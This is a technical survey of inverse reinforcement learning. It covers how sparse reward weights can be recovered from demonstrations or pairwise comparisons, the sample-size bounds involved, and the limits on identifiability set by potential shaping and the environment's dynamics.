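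They solved this by using an algorithm to choose the demonstration tasks. In each task, the expert inserts the probe between two particular objects, and the algorithm records which one she presses. This continues until the results rank all the objects that can be compared. In a test environment with six objects, covering every neighbouring pair would take 12 demonstrations, and the algorithm is designed to need fewer.

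### One demonstration and 37 features

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) learns from a single demonstration. The algorithm plans a new trajectory after each change in the weights and keeps the change only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in cost or feature counts. The samples therefore include clearly bad trajectories, such as one that goes straight through an obstacle.

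The method applies an elastic net penalty, which combines an L1 and a squared penalty, to the change in the weights at each step, Δw, rather than to the weights themselves. This encourages the algorithm to adjust only a few weights at a time. Every weight starts at 0.01, so a weight that the algorithm never adjusts stays at 0.01 instead of becoming zero.

The first tests simulated a point moving to a target past one, four or five obstacles. The learned costs produced trajectories whose true cost was 1%, 19% and 13% above the minimum, respectively. In the four-obstacle task, Mehrdad and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm. Without the elastic net, the point always reached the target but often hit obstacles. The elastic net therefore improved the behaviour, but this does not show that it selected the right features.

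The second test used a simulated Kuka arm with seven joints, four box-shaped obstacles and 37 features, 32 of which measured the distance between a part of the arm and an obstacle. Mehrdad and colleagues replaced the elastic net with a constraint that kept every weight between 0 and 1. The learned movement's cost was 14% higher than the best movement's. After they moved the obstacles and the target, the learned movement's true cost was twice that of the supposedly best one, although the learned movement avoided the obstacles and the other hit them.

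They compared their method with a 2010 precursor to Kalakrishnan and colleagues' method that used 20 local samples. The earlier method failed to avoid the obstacle in the simplest task and left the Kuka arm almost motionless. One feature rewarded progress to the target while another penalised distance from a resting state, and the local samples did not separate their opposing effects. The demonstrations were generated from known weights, but the published comparisons cover only trajectories and their costs, not how well the method recovered the weights.

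### A grid world with a known sparse reward

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare recovered rewards with the true reward on a grid of 36 cells, each with its own candidate feature. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero in the other 34. The expert follows a softmax policy and must limit the time it spends in two marked areas.

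They required ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 instead of adding a penalty. The largest value of w·(μ̂ − μ) over all such weights is the largest absolute gap in any single feature, so the dual problem balances entropy against the worst-matched feature. With a bound on ‖w‖₂, it balances entropy against the Euclidean length of the whole vector of gaps.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran both versions with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories, drawing ten datasets of each size. The L1 bound gave rewards much closer to the true one, whether or not the algorithm was given the limits on the marked areas, although the policy error was large without them. They suggest that sparsity explains why the L1 bound gave better rewards.

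The test favoured the L1 method by setting its bound to exactly 1, the sum of the true reward's absolute values. This puts the true reward on an edge of the permitted region, where nearly all the weights are zero. The bound on ‖w‖₂ was also exactly right, at 1/√2, but the region it permits is a ball, which has no edges. A real observer would not know either number and would have to choose the bound from the data. A bound that is too tight or too loose might reduce L1's advantage. The experiment also does not show how the method would perform if many cells had small rewards.

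### Selecting features in other ways

An L1 penalty has no effect if the method already requires non-negative weights with a fixed sum. In *Inverse KKT*, Englert, Vien and Toussaint look for cost functions under which the demonstrated movement satisfies the conditions for an optimum, which avoids solving the forward problem. To exclude the zero solution, they require non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every permitted vector then has an L1 norm of 1, so the penalty is the same for all of them. They suggest two other ways to get sparse weights: subtracting the sum of squared weights from the loss, or requiring the weights' pth powers to add up to 1 for some p above 2. They note that the second makes the problem non-convex, and the first can do so too.

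Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build new features by combining simple ones, which helps when the expert cares about a combination. In their highway simulation, the "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver avoids speeding near police cars. A weighted sum of separate speed and lane features cannot express the lawful driver's rule, and L1 selection could find it only if the candidate features already included the combination of speed and lane.

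They tested each learned reward on a new stretch of highway:

| Method | Wrong actions, lawful driver | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosting, started from a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Boosting, started from all features | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 1.05 |

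Boosting also creates new features, but it has no step for discarding irrelevant ones. Levine and colleagues say that the many irrelevant features made it perform poorly. It did better when they started it from a feature they knew to be relevant. The driver then matched the expert's average speed exactly but still sometimes sped in the right lane. The comparison did not include an L1-penalised method, so it cannot show which form of selection is better.

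Ranking features one at a time takes much less computation. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) use the state variables and their second-order terms as candidate features. Under the softmax model, a trajectory's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant, so a feature that affects the reward should be related to the log-probability. They estimate the log-probability from how densely the demonstrations cover each state, keep the features most strongly related to it, and fit their weights by maximum entropy.

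Feature selection improved the score in one of the three tasks. In that task, balancing a pole on a cart, the maximum score is 500, and the score was 455 with the selected features, 115 with the full list and 93 with hand-picked features. In the other two tasks, the full list did about as well as the selected features. The cart task had 200 demonstrations and 14 candidate features, so irrelevant features can do harm even when there are more demonstrations than candidate features.

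The version with third-order terms, which Baimukashev and colleagues tested on simulated walking robots, had far more candidates. The rewards it found led to these scores under the true reward:

| Robot | State variables only | Selected features | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,222 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker | 1,157 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,923 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

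For the half-cheetah, the total recovered reward correlated with the total true reward at 0.78 across 150 trajectories. Doubling the weights on the terms containing forward velocity made the robot faster, and halving them made it slower. But the true reward depends on distance travelled and torque, neither of which was on the candidate list, so the experiment cannot show whether the method finds the true support.

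Ranking features separately may also keep two features that are nearly copies, because both score well, whereas an L1 penalty often keeps just one. Using the density of states as a substitute for the reward is another risk. A walking robot passes through some postures often because its body makes them hard to avoid, and features that describe those postures may score well even if the reward does not depend on them.

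Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest feature functions that can express a time-varying reward at every step, without starting from a list of candidates. This number is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at successive steps. Minimising the rank is hard. The usual convex substitute is the sum of the singular values, which is their L1 norm. The recovered functions need not correspond to any named feature, since any invertible linear transformation of them would express the reward equally well.

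They also solve exactly the sparsity problem of finding the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. This takes polynomial time because the order of the time steps limits the possibilities. Candidate features have no such order, so the method cannot be used to find a sparse weight vector.

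### Where features outnumbered demonstrations

Few of these experiments tested an L1 penalty with more candidate features than trajectories:

| Experiment | Features, d | Demonstrations, n | L1 limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, one obstacle | 7 | 1 | No, only on their changes |
| Kuka arm | 37 | 1 | No |
| Grid world | 36 | 10 to 10,000 | Yes |
| Pendulum, cart and two-link arm | 9 to 27 | 100 to 200 | No |
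| Walking robots | 363 to 4,059 | 100 to 150 | No |

The walking robots had the largest lists of candidate features, but only during feature selection. When Baimukashev and colleagues fitted the weights, they had at most 20 features and at least seven trajectories per feature.

The single Kuka demonstration (n = 1) contains more information than one data point would. It lasts 100 time steps and the arm has seven joints, so by the counting rule for the recovery matrix, it could supply up to 700 equations for the 37 weights and 14 other unknowns. The weights on features for obstacles that the arm never approaches would still be undetermined.

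Only the grid world's smallest datasets, with ten trajectories for 36 features, combined an L1 limit on the weights, a known sparse reward and more features than trajectories. Each trajectory was 10,000 steps long, but because of discounting, the early steps supplied most of the evidence.

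## How many demonstrations are enough

The number of demonstrations an observer needs depends on the observer's goal. An imitator that only has to match the expert's performance can handle very many candidate features. Estimating the expert's reward weights is harder, and identifying exactly which weights are non-zero is usually harder still.

| Target | How the data requirement grows with d |
|---|---|
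| Performing as well as the expert | log d, without assuming sparsity |
| Estimating arbitrary weights | d |
| Estimating k-sparse weights | k log d for pairwise comparisons, under conditions on the features |
| Finding the exact support | k log d for random linear measurements; no known theorem for demonstrations |

### Performing as well as the expert

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), treat imitation as a game between a learner, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the reward weights. The learner tries to beat the expert by as much as possible under weights that the opponent chooses to make this difficult:

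max over π, min over w, of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E.

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. If the sign of a weight is unknown, the observer adds a second copy of the feature with its sign reversed. For any fixed weights, some policy is at least as good as the expert's, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the learner can mix policies to do at least as well as the expert on average, whatever the weights are.

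Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy falls short of the expert. At the end, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies. The weights belong to the imaginary opponent and are not an estimate of the expert's weights. None of them reaches zero, because each round multiplies them by positive numbers.

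The number of trajectories follows from how well n recordings pin down each feature expectation. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, a discounted feature count is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size. Hoeffding's inequality then says that the average of n counts misses its expectation by more than ε′ with probability at most 2exp(−n(ε′(1 − γ))²/2). Adding this up over d features and requiring a total of at most δ gives

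n ≥ (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2d/δ).

Because the weights add up to 1, an error of ε′ in every average changes the comparison with the expert by at most ε′. Syed and Schapire set ε′ = ε/3 to guarantee a value within ε of the expert's, assuming exact planning, long recordings and a reward that is exactly linear in the features.

The logarithm does not depend on sparsity, since a weight of 1/d on every feature is as acceptable as a single weight of 1. Abbeel and Ng's original bound has an extra factor of d because they required the whole vector of feature expectations to be within ε in Euclidean length, which takes an accuracy of about ε/√d in each entry. At γ = 0.9, with an allowed shortfall of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value) and a 5% chance of failure, the bounds are:

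| Candidate features, signs unknown | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 360,000 trajectories | 17,000 trajectories |
| 2,000 | 4.5 million trajectories | 22,000 trajectories |

Syed and Schapire believe their tighter bound on the number of demonstrations needed also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Both bounds are for the worst case, but Abbeel and Ng's driving controller imitated each driving style after a two-minute demonstration.

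Limiting the sum of absolute weights keeps the dependence on d mild. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar guarantee for weights of limited Euclidean length, but there the shortfall depends on the total variance of the feature counts, which usually grows as features are added.

### Estimating arbitrary weights

The main results of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, concern the weights themselves. They analyse the maximum entropy loss without an L1 penalty, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Let C be the matrix of second derivatives of this loss at the true weights w. They measure the error of an estimate ŵ by

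(ŵ − w)ᵀC(ŵ − w).

If actions have deterministic outcomes and the scale of the expert's randomness is 1, C is the covariance matrix of the feature counts. The error is then the variance of the mistake in total reward across the expert's trajectories. Mistakes that would hardly change the expert's behaviour therefore add little to the error.

When the expert is a softmax expert with a linear reward, this error is at most of order d·log(1/δ)/n, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do much better. Even if the observer already knows that the weights lie in a small neighbourhood, any estimator has an error of at least order d/n with probability at least one half for some weights in that neighbourhood. But the neighbourhood extends in all d directions, so the lower bound does not rule out a faster rate for sparse weights.

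The upper bound requires C to be positive in every direction. The example of the cyclist with two routes and four features doesn't meet this condition, because her choices depend on only one combination of the weights. In such cases, the analysis can still cover the directions that the observed behaviour determines.

The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which rules out having more features than trajectories. With deterministic outcomes, the number of trajectories n must be at least of order B²d/c, where d is the number of features, B is the furthest that a trajectory's feature counts can be from their average, and c is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The eigenvalues of C add up to at most B², so c is at most B²/d, and the minimum is at least of order d². For 200 features, that is 40,000 trajectories, ignoring constant factors. A second version of the theorem has no minimum, but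 its bound is larger by a factor that grows with the permitted size of the weights.

Random outcomes make estimation harder. If a raised bridge sometimes forces the cyclist to detour, her feature counts vary for reasons unrelated to her preferences. The theorem then replaces d with an "effective dimension" that may be larger. Fitting the probabilities of her actions instead of matching her feature counts should avoid this noise, but the loss used for that fit is no longer convex when outcomes are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

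### Sparse weights and pairwise comparisons

Sparsity reduces the dependence on d in a simpler problem. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between two options. If the options have features x₀ and x₁, the person chooses the first with log-odds w·(x₀ − x₁), just as a softmax expert would. The number of comparisons is n, and each supplies at most one bit.

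Let X be the matrix whose rows are the differences x₀ − x₁, and let G = XᵀX/n be its Gram matrix. The average squared error in the predicted log-odds is (ŵ − w)ᵀG(ŵ − w). Without sparsity, the best achievable error is of order d/n. Yao and colleagues show that for k-sparse weights it falls to order

(k/n)·log(d/k).

Identifying which k of the d features determine the reward takes at least on the order of k log(d/k) demonstrations. The logarithm of the number of possible supports (sets of k features) is roughly k log(d/k), and each demonstration gives only limited information about which support is right. An exhaustive search over supports attains this rate.

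Their practical alternative adds an L1 penalty to the average negative log-likelihood. The penalty λ is proportional to √(log(2d/δ)/n), and the observer does not need to know k. Without any condition on how the features are correlated, the error is of order √(k log d/n), known as the slow rate. It improves to k log d/n, the fast rate, if G satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition considers every set S of at most k features and every vector h whose absolute entries outside S add up to at most three times those inside. For each such h, it requires

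hᵀGh ≥ ½‖h‖².

This condition is a stricter version of the null space property. It excludes directions that the comparisons can barely detect, as well as those they cannot detect at all. Two features with identical columns, like features 1 and 5 in the five-feature example, violate it.

With all constants set to 1 and k = 20, an error of 0.1 would take these numbers of comparisons:

| Rate | d = 2,048 | d = 4,096 |
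|---|---|---|
| Not sparse, d/n | 20,480 | 40,960 |
| Best sparse rate, (k/n)·log(d/k) | 926 | 1,064 |
| L1, fast rate | 1,525 | 1,664 |
| L1, slow rate | 15,250 | 16,636 |

At d = 2,048, the best sparse rate requires 22 times fewer comparisons than the general rate, and the fast L1 rate requires 13 times fewer. Both sparse rates require fewer comparisons than there are features. In that case, however, the proven lower bound is slightly weaker, because it depends on the rank of G, which cannot exceed n.

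The fast-rate theorem shows how the number of demonstrations needed scales, but its constant is too large to give a usable number for 2,048 features. Applied to one feature at a time, the restricted eigenvalue condition requires an average squared difference of at least ½ in each feature, so with 2,048 features some pairs of options must be at least 32 apart. Yao and colleagues treat the largest distance as fixed, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with it, because the proof allows for choices so lopsided that they carry almost no information. For weights of length up to 1, a distance of 32 makes the constant larger than 10²⁸. A sharper proof could probably avoid this, because a reward with only a few nonzero weights cannot add up small differences in all 2,048 features.

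### Tests on language-model rewards

Yao and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty on reward models, which are trained to give higher scores to the language model responses people prefer. In one experiment, they froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a final layer of 2,048 weights on human comparisons. They set λ to 0.5/√n without tuning it. The penalty raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by at least three percentage points, including when they trained on 800 comparisons, less than half the number of features.

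The penalised layer used about 92 features after 800 comparisons and 154 after 3,200 on one dataset, and 86 and then 147 on another. If the true support had only about 90 features and the method had found them all, the number should have levelled off. It may have grown because the method detected weaker preferences with more data, or because the preferences are not sparse in these features. There are no true weights to check against. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a tuned penalty on squared weights, which might have improved accuracy without selecting features.

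In a second experiment, they retrained the whole language model and penalised only the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points across three models and two datasets. They compared the best of 13 penalties with a single unpenalised baseline, so part of this small gain may come from having more attempts.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, select features before fitting a reward. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They keep the 128 directions that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, by the largest margins, and the 128 with the largest margins the other way. A small neural network then turns the state's projections onto these 256 directions into a score. With about 1,000 labelled pairs per dataset for training, the accuracies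 on Gemma-2-9B were:

| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

A small reward network can learn from little data, but random directions did nearly as well as selected ones. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones people care about. The selected directions did slightly better than the full internal state when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter new training data written by the language model. The resulting models scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher, which they attribute to features that are more reliable when the data change.

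### From comparisons to demonstrations

Yao and colleagues assume that the answers are independent once the pairs are fixed. The steps of a trajectory are dependent, since each action affects which state comes next. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore treat whole trajectories as the independent units. Within a trajectory, the random part of a softmax expert's choice still has mean zero given everything that came before, so the contributions of successive choices to C add up. With fifty equally informative decisions per trajectory, C is fifty times as large as with one. Long demonstrations can thus partly make up for a small n, provided that the decisions involve different trade-offs.

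The expert's influence over which states appear is a more serious obstacle. An experimenter can design pairs of options so that G satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition, but in demonstrations the expert's preferences determine the corresponding matrix. A cyclist who hates hills seldom reaches junctions where she must choose between two hilly roads. Strong preferences also make individual choices less informative about the sizes of the weights. A choice with probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a toss-up but 0.008, about 31 times less, for the traffic-averse cyclist's choice of the canal.

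Correlated features add to the problem. Two features as closely correlated as x and x² violate the restricted eigenvalue condition even for k = 1, and they also rule out the earlier guarantee for basis pursuit. Yao and colleagues mention a stricter but simpler condition, which requires every off-diagonal entry of G to be at most 1/(32k), or about 0.0016 for 20 true features.

Planning causes a different difficulty because the value of later states makes the log-odds of an action non-linear in w, whereas the log-odds in a pairwise comparison are linear. If outcomes are deterministic and the starting state is known, treating each demonstration as a single softmax choice among trajectories restores linearity. But the matrix C still depends on w, since the weights determine which trajectories are likely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that C changes only gradually as the weights move, and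 their minimum sample size ensures that the estimate is close enough to the true weights for this to help. A fast rate for sparse weights would need a similar argument that works when n is smaller than d.

A slow rate does carry over, and it takes only a short argument. The maximum entropy loss on the recorded data differs from its expected value only by the linear term w·(μ̂ − μ_E). Suppose λ is at least as large as the error in every demonstrated average. Comparing the penalised loss at the estimate ŵ with that at the true weights w gives

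expected loss at ŵ − expected loss at w ≤ λ(‖ŵ‖₁ + ‖w‖₁) + λ(‖w‖₁ − ‖ŵ‖₁) = 2λ‖w‖₁.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learned one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For 2,048 features with counts between 0 and 1, and 20 equal weights of total size 4.5, about 45,000 trajectories guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Doubling the number of features raises this to about 48,000. The bound doesn't require sparsity or any condition on correlations, but it limits only the error in the learned behaviour, not the error in the learned weights.

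An observer who wants to exploit sparsity should also penalise the reward weights rather than the parameters of a policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares reward learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. The paper constructs a task with a k-sparse true reward in which direct optimization has an error of at least order d/n, while reward learning attains the sparse rates. Direct optimization distorts the structure of the reward in this task, so its sparsity no longer helps.

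### Finding the exact support

A sufficiently accurate estimate of the weights is also enough to identify the support. If the estimate is within a distance e of the true weights and every non-zero true weight has size greater than 2e, setting all estimated weights of size e or less to zero removes every false feature and keeps every true one. This also works in some cases where LASSO alone selects a false feature. In the earlier three-feature example with λ = 0.1, any cut-off between 0.07 and 0.86 gives the right support.

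This takes more comparisons when the true weights are small. If 20 equal weights have a total length of 1, each is about 0.22, so the squared error must be below 0.0125. At the fast L1 rate with constants set to 1, that takes 12,200 comparisons instead of 1,525. But finding the support this way uses more comparisons than necessary, because a bound on the error's total length allows for the whole error falling on one feature. Wainwright's threshold for random, noise-free measurements is about 305 rows for the same d and k.

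No published theorem appears to guarantee that an L1 penalty recovers the support from demonstrations when features outnumber trajectories. The closest results address other questions. Komanduru and Honorio's L1 guarantee concerns whether the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions sparsity only as one possible structure for a reward model. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) represent an unknown cost as a weighted sum of functions and bound the error from using a finite set of demonstrations. They look for a cost under which the expert is nearly optimal and don't try to identify the few functions that matter.

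Other work tries to estimate every reward that is compatible with the expert's behaviour. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with S states, A actions and T steps, this takes at least of order

(T³SA/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S)

samples from a simulator, where ε is the desired accuracy. If each state is its own candidate feature, the requirement grows with d². *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) considers tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and shows that even some further regularity assumptions do not remove the dependence on the number of states. These results do not rule out an efficient method for sparse rewards, because recovering one sparse vector is a much narrower task than mapping all compatible rewards.

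When no theorem gives the number of demonstrations needed, an observer who knows the dynamics can estimate it by simulation. The observer picks a plausible sparse reward, generates n softmax trajectories in the actual environment, fits the weights with an L1 penalty and checks whether the nonzero weights fall on the right features. Repeating this for many rewards and several values of n shows how often the method would succeed for softmax experts. It can also reveal pairs of features that cannot be told apart in that environment.

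## Ambiguity that exact knowledge of the policy leaves

With unlimited demonstrations, an observer would know exactly how likely the expert is to take each action. The reward weights could still be ambiguous, because different rewards can produce the same policy. From here on, we assume the observer knows both the policy and the dynamics exactly.

### Changes that leave the policy as it was

An observer can infer the scale of an expert's rewards from her choices if she follows a softmax policy with a known temperature, but not if she always chooses optimally.

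Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and does not change how actions compare. This assumes that the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. If the expert can end the task, a positive c gives her a reason to continue.

Potential shaping is a much larger family of changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

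(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

since every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The expert cannot change where she starts, so her policy stays the same. Adding a constant is the special case in which the potential is the same everywhere. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe in every environment.

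Observing the expert in only one environment leaves further ambiguity, because a change to the reward only has to preserve the expert's behaviour under that environment's dynamics. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call one such change S′-redistribution. It changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps the average for each state and action, which is all the expert responds to. A walker who slips on an icy step half the time makes the same choices whether her reward is −2 for each slip or −1 for each attempt. The reward for a transition that never happens can be any number.

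Rewards in states that the expert cannot reach are equally unconstrained. An L1 penalty gives features found only in those states a weight of zero, as with the soft objects that the probe never touched. An optimal expert also avoids some states that she could reach, which shows only that they are not attractive enough for her to visit.

The expert may also care about things that she sees but cannot influence. If a cyclist hates rain but gets equally wet on every route, her dislike lowers the value of rainy mornings without affecting her choice of route. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward cannot be identified from any number of experts if the state includes an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the actions and the other variables, as rain does here.

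### How large the set of compatible rewards is

For a softmax expert, Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of compatible rewards. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy with v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is the softmax identity solved for the reward, but we still have to prove that v is the value function for that reward. If the true value exceeds v by at most g in every state, the Bellman equation limits the excess to γg. Since γ < 1, the largest excess cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the true value cannot fall below v. With 25 states and five actions, there are 125 unknown reward values, and the reward functions compatible with the policy form a 25-dimensional family.

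Any two members of this family differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the more general result that two rewards that may also depend on the next state produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses randomly at each step but values the future as if she would act optimally from then on.

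An optimal expert leaves far more of the reward undetermined. The observer can build a compatible reward by choosing any values for the states, giving each optimal action the reward that makes it worth its state's value, and giving every other action any reward that makes it worth less. If each of the 25 states has a single best action, the observer can choose 25 values freely and then 100 rewards subject only to an upper limit, so the policy supplies inequalities but no equations. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else is always compatible.

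Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result. By this standard a softmax policy is very informative, because all the rewards compatible with it rank every possible policy in the same order in the original environment. Rewards compatible with an optimal expert agree on which policies are best but, except in trivial cases, can disagree about the order of the rest. Compatible rewards can also differ in their support, because potential shaping can turn zero rewards into non-zero ones and the reverse.

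### How many weights one policy can determine

Restricting the reward to a list of features removes some of this ambiguity, and the limit follows from eliminating the state values. Let F be the table of feature values, with one row for each state and action and one column for each of the d features. Stacking the softmax identity gives

Fw = log π + MV,

where V is the list of state values. The row of M for state s and action a has a 1 in the column for s, minus γ times the probabilities of the next states. The columns of M are independent, because taking the rows for one action per state gives a matrix of the form I − γP, which has an inverse. So M has rank |S|, and exactly |S||A| − |S| independent combinations of its rows equal zero. If N is the matrix of these combinations, then NM = 0 and

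NFw = N log π.

The reduced measurement matrix A = NF therefore has |S|(|A| − 1) rows. In an environment with 25 states and five actions, one softmax policy can determine at most 100 weights, no matter how many times the observer sees the expert act.

With more than 100 features, the observer has to assume that the weights are sparse, and the spark test from noise-free measurement applies to NF. The policy determines every k-sparse weight vector if and only if the spark of NF exceeds 2k. Because NF has 100 rows, its spark is at most 101, so k can be at most 50, and the limit may be lower depending on the features.

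Suppose first that each of the 25 states has its own feature and that the expert can stand still or move to a neighbouring square of a grid. A potential that varied between neighbours would make the reward depend on the action, which these features cannot express, so the policy determines the reward up to an added constant. Changing that constant changes all 25 weights, so the spark is 25 and the policy identifies any reward that is non-zero in at most 12 states. Minimising the L1 norm also recovers any such reward, because the constant that minimises the sum of absolute rewards makes their median zero, and the median is already zero if more than half of the states have no reward.

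If each state-action pair has its own feature, a potential at one corner of the grid changes the rewards for the five actions available there and for the two moves that enter it from neighbouring squares. The seven corresponding columns of NF are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 7. The guarantee then covers at most three non-zero weights, and a larger grid would not raise this limit.

The features can also make the weights ambiguous. This environment's feature table has 125 rows, one for each state-action pair, so at most 125 of its columns can be independent. With 200 features, the weights can change in at least 75 independent directions without changing the reward of any state-action pair. Changing the dynamics cannot distinguish weight vectors that differ only in these directions, although adding new states might.

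### A sparser reward than the true one

A small example shows how an L1 penalty chooses among equivalent rewards. A softmax expert lives near a café. At home she can set off for the café or stay in, and at the café she can go home by bus or on foot. Every action takes one step, and γ = 0.9. Her true reward is 1 for each step that begins at the café, however she leaves. From home she sets off 64% of the time, and at the café she is equally likely to take the bus or walk.

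With a feature for each state and action, the policy gives two equations for four weights. The first is w_bus = w_foot. The second compares two ways of spending two steps and ending up at home, which are going to the café and taking the bus back, or staying in twice:

w_off + 0.9w_bus − 1.9w_stay = 0.9.

Three of the solutions are:

| Explanation | Set off | Stay in | Bus | On foot | Sum of absolute weights |
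|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being at the café (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likes setting off | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dislikes staying in | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

All three rewards produce exactly the same policy. Basis pursuit returns the dislike of staying in, which is sparser than the true reward and has a smaller absolute sum. Rescaling the columns to equal length would give the two false rewards equal absolute sums, but the true reward's would still be larger. Adding a feature for being at the café would make the true reward just as sparse as the others, with an absolute sum of 1, but basis pursuit would still return the dislike of staying in.

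The mistake can't be detected until the dynamics change. Suppose the road closes, so that setting off brings the expert straight back home. She then has no reason to prefer either action and sets off half the time. An agent who likes setting off would do so 71% of the time, and one who dislikes staying in would set off 62% of the time.

This does not contradict Ng and colleagues' theorem. The added reward for setting off comes from potential shaping of the true reward, with a potential of 1 at the café and 0 at home. If the added reward depended on where the expert actually arrives, she would get 0.9 for reaching the café and nothing for a failed attempt, so the added reward would disappear when the road closed. But the candidate features depend only on the state and action, so the fitted reward incorporates the old dynamics, giving her a reward for setting off because that used to lead to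 the café.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones at all, some pairs of compatible rewards are as far apart in the new environment as any two rewards can be. This roughly means that they rank policies in opposite orders. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided that actions have some effect on the next state.

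These results concern the worst case and allow rewards of any size, so a very large reward can magnify a tiny change in a probability. Keeping the rewards small, as an L1 penalty tends to do, offers some protection. If no reward exceeds B in absolute value, moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another changes an expected reward by at most 0.02B. Small rewards would not help much with a closed road, because closing a road moves all of the probability.

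### A known deadline

The limit of |S|(|A| − 1) equations assumes that the expert's policy stays the same over time. If she knows that the task ends after T steps, her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, even though her reward does not. Each time step has its own choice probabilities and state values. Eliminating the state values leaves up to T|S|(|A| − 1) equations for the same weights, though many may be redundant.

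Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) turn this into a test in *Learning True Objectives*. They stack the softmax identity over all states the expert can reach at each time and compute the set K of reward changes that some change in the state values could offset. The policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when K contains only constants. This can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

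For a reward made of features, they intersect K with the set of rewards that the features can express. If the features are independent and the intersection contains only zero, the weights are exactly identifiable. This is equivalent to the rank condition on NF. They note that the same construction works for any restricted set of rewards. Applied to k-sparse vectors, it gives the spark test again, because two k-sparse rewards can be confused only if K contains their difference, which has at most 2k non-zero weights.

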